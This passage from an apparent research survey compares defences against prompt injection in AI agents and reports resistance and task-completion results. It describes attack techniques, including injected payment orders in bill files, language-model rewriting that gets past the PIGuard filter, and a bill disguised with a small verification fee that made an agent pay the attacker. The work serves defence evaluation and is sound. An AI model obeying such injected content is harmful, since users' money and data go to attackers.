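| Agent and model | Unattacked tasks completed | Resisted, plan lacks the calls | Resisted, plan may contain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% ± 18.9 | 291 of 291 | 139 of 141 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% ± 20.0 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
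| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% ± 22.0 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori without endorsement, Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% ± 24.2 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori without endorsement, MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% ± 23.3 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 98 of 99 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% ± 21.4 | 240 of 241 | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 97 of 97 | 134 of 134 |
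| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 216 of 216 | 141 of 141 |

The intervals are wide because there are only 16 tasks, and running each task three times adds little information. With GPT-5.2, Randori's true completion rate could be from 56% to 94%, so the test cannot distinguish Randori from CaMeL run without policies. The intervals overlap even for the two agents that scored 75% and 37.5%, but both attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would separate them better.

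Randori's lead over CaMeL with policies also reflects differences other than label tracking. Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and its planner is allowed to endorse data. With MiMo-v2.5, removing endorsement cut Randori's lead of 27 percentage points by about 10. The difference in policies may account for much of the rest. However, Randori is at a disadvantage because its planner has to write in a language that no model saw in training, while CaMeL's planner writes Python.

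Three of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and then do something that requires trusted data, such as sending money. Randori cannot complete these without endorsement. Two of the three are hard for it even with endorsement, so the results understate how much usefulness is lost when endorsement is removed.

### What a perfect score measures

In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that will never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no call that could carry out an injected order to send money. An agent that commits to its plan first generally resists these attacks even without labels, so only the other 47 pairs can test the enforcement.

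A score of 144 out of 144 from such an agent is therefore better read as 47 out of 47. According to Garby and colleagues, a perfect result on 47 pairs is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

The CaMeL reruns suggest that even the 47 pairs are a weak test. With its policies switched off, CaMeL resisted the attack in 617 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. The policies could have prevented at most five successful attacks in those runs, and switching them on cut the share of tasks completed by almost half. These counts are rough because many CaMeL runs never finished (with GPT-5.2 and no policies, only 240 of 432 attacked runs produced a security result). The attacks hardly ever reached the checks, so the main reason to trust the checks is still the argument for why they work.

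Two of CaMeL's five failures came from the group of 97, where the plan should have been enough to prevent them. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a small interpreter with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran, even though no untrusted text had reached the planner.

The typed agents TACIT and ELBA can write new code after reading untrusted data, so the division into 97 and 47 does not apply to them. For these agents, every pair depends on the model's own resistance and on the checks.

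### Forcing the model to obey

Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four models: Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The setting combines 21 user tasks with 5 injection tasks, which gives 105 pairs. Both agents resisted all 105 attacks with every model and every standard wording of the attack, even with their policies off.

AgentDojo's attacks no longer distinguish one design from another, because frontier models resist its injections without any defence. Kravchenko and colleagues left the benchmark out of their tests for this reason. Models that resist these injections may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Zhou and colleagues point to GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, which consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

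Usefulness still varies a great deal. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Without policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. Garby and colleagues quote slightly different scores from an earlier version of the system, then named TypeGuard. ELBA's lead with policies on is more convincing in the runs with attacks, where it was clear for all four models, though those runs repeat the same 21 tasks five times each.

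To test the policies themselves, Zhou and colleagues modified ELBA so that the model could not ignore the attack. ELBA normally gives a sub-agent a task followed by the data to work on. In the modified version, whenever the data contained the marker that opens AgentDojo's simplest injection, the program deleted the task and sent only the data, leaving the attacker's text as the sub-agent's instructions. The researchers ran all 105 pairs seven times with each model, for 735 runs per model.

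| Model | Resisted, with policies | Resisted, without | User tasks completed, with policies | Completed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT-5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

This is much better evidence for the label checks than the standard test, because up to 42% of the attacks succeeded when the policies were off. The checks stopped all of those attacks, but they also reduced the number of completed tasks by a third or more.

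The column's perfect results include a correction. AgentDojo's code had marked 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies as successful attacks because the agent opened a fixed web address. The policies deliberately allow this, but they would block an address that carried data or any request made after the agent had read something sensitive. Zhou and colleagues checked all 29 runs by hand and found no violation.

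The test still has limits. Most of the attacks failed even without policies, so a sub-agent that receives only the attacker's text does not always carry out the attack. All the attacks came from the same five injection tasks, and none targeted a gap in the policies. A hijacked sub-agent with information about the policies might look for a harmful action they permit.

### Attackers who adapt

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced AgentDojo's fixed attacks with a language model that rewrites them over six rounds. The attacking model is given the success rate of each earlier version, generates a possible explanation for it, and writes a new version. It is not told which defence the agent uses. The researchers tested ten defences with five models on the banking, Slack and travel tasks.

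Filters that look for instructions did badly against rewritten attacks. PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of rewritten attacks succeeded. Rewriting barely helped against CaMeL, because it does not change an injection's label. Between 0% and 1.8% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded, depending on the model, and all of the successes were in the travel setting.

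Agents using CaMeL completed 26% to 53% of unattacked tasks in this study, compared with 63% to 90% for agents without a defence. Agents using Progent, which limits permissions instead of tracking data, completed 58% to 79%. Up to 7.7% of the rewritten attacks got past Progent.

The attack also ran for only six rounds, a modest effort, and an attacker whose attempts all fail has no successes to learn from. The much stronger attacks by Nasr and colleagues are not evidence against CaMeL either. As Ma and colleagues point out, the defences those attacks broke relied on prompts, training or filters, and none restricted the agent's actions from outside the model.

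### The altered bill

In AgentDojo's bill-paying task, the standard attack inserts a message into the bill file telling the AI assistant to send a payment to the attacker's account. PIGuard deletes nearly all of that message. AutoDojo's version of the attack makes the file look like an ordinary bill, with a verification fee of 0.01, a payee account and a notice that the payment destination has changed. PIGuard left this version unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

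Randori failed twice, both times with GPT-5.2 on the same pair of user task and attack. The user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a payment request. The planner had endorsed the file because the user's task required it. According to Garby and colleagues, the same case was one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's designers placed it outside their threat model.

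Suppose two versions of a bill can reach the agent, one with the electricity company's account number and the other with that of an attacker who had access to the folder. Both arrive through the same tool, so both are labeled "untrusted", and the user's request is the same. A rule that depends only on the request and the labels has to treat the two bills alike, so the payment tool refuses both unless endorsement is used, in which case it pays both.

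Garby and colleagues report that Randori blocks the attack when it cannot endorse data. The payment tool's design supports this claim more than the test does, because they ran the version without endorsement only on the two models that had already resisted every attack.

A more informative label would need more information about the file. If the company signed its bills, ordinary code could verify the signature and label the genuine bill as the company's. A policy could then accept that bill and refuse the other. But an attacker who broke into the company's billing system could sign a forgery, which would get the same label as a genuine bill.

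*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested false data more broadly, on agents using GPT-5.2. CaMeL in its strict mode stopped every attack, while the other defences each let through between 22.2% and 50.0%. A design that only fixes the plan in advance let through 40.7%. The paper attributes CaMeL's result to precise policies and warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

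It is sometimes unclear whether a changed document is an attack. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who have a part in the user's task from bystanders whose text the agent comes across. A company that sends a bill is entitled to raise the amount, but the same change is an attack if an unrelated email causes it. A job applicant may describe their own skills in a CV but may not state that the human resources department has approved them. An integrity label does not record these differences in what the author of a text is entitled to decide.

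Some AgentDojo tasks leave it unclear who wrote the injected text. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Dora's website, where AgentDojo places the injection in the main text of the page. Nothing indicates whether Dora or an intruder wrote it, so a defence has no basis for deciding whose wishes it expresses.

Requests that rely on a document are common. Ma and colleagues sorted the 57 user tasks in their test by how much the user leaves to outside content. In 17 tasks, the user specifies everything. In another 36, the user names the action but leaves a detail, such as the amount or the payee, for the agent to find in the data. The remaining 4 leave the action open too, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this last kind of request separately because the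 user has authorised the agent to follow outside instructions. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, rewritten attacks succeeded 79.2% of the time on tasks that left the action open and 32.3% of the time on tasks that specified everything.

TACIT's only failure, caused by a planted hotel review, is mostly due to how AgentDojo scores attacks. AgentDojo searches the agent's answer for the attacker's words and counts the attack as successful even if the agent was only quoting reviews. Garby and colleagues trace the other successful attack on CaMeL to the same cause. No tool call takes place, so a policy on tool calls has nothing to block.

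### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring an agent to change its plan because of something it finds, so the benchmark favors designs that set the plan in advance. The FIDES team's classification implies that about 20 tasks are data-dependent, but its definition is broader, and a program with branches written in advance can handle some of those tasks.

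AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require replanning. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and involve more tools and applications. Every task also includes at least one instruction from outside that the agent has to follow, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions will fail these tasks. For example, a bank might demand a one-time password that it has just sent by email, or GitHub might reject a change until the agent has fetched the latest version.

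CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attack on it succeeded. The lack of successful attacks is weak evidence of security, because an agent that completes no tasks is hard to misuse. With GPT-4o, an agent without a defence completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of the attacks on it succeeded. Progent, which kept most of its usefulness on AgentDojo, completed 6.7% of the tasks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had the best balance of usefulness and security. It completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of the attacks on it succeeded, but it offers no security guarantee.

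The set-up put CaMeL at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers instructed the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, but a system with policies would normally need to ask in order to get past a blocked step. CaMeL also needs policies written for each setting, which Ma and colleagues gave as their reason for leaving it out when they ran their own attacks on AgentDyn.

The comparison did not include FIDES or ELBA, whose planners can choose a new step after reading data. Some of AgentDyn's helpful instructions come from sources that a developer could reasonably label as trusted, such as an error message from the bank's own tool. An agent that tracks labels and can replan might follow those instructions without also following ones in a stranger's email. CaMeL's score of zero is therefore much stronger evidence against committing to a whole plan in advance than against using labels.

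MetaPI adds attacks to existing usefulness benchmarks, which avoids having to invent new tasks. A language model reads a record of the agent doing a task, finds text that an outsider could plausibly have written, and chooses an attack goal that exceeds that outsider's authority. A second stage searches for wording that works against the particular agent and defence. Wang and colleagues used MetaPI to test defences including CaMeL on personal-assistant, customer-service and command-line tasks, and found that none was consistently both secure and useful.
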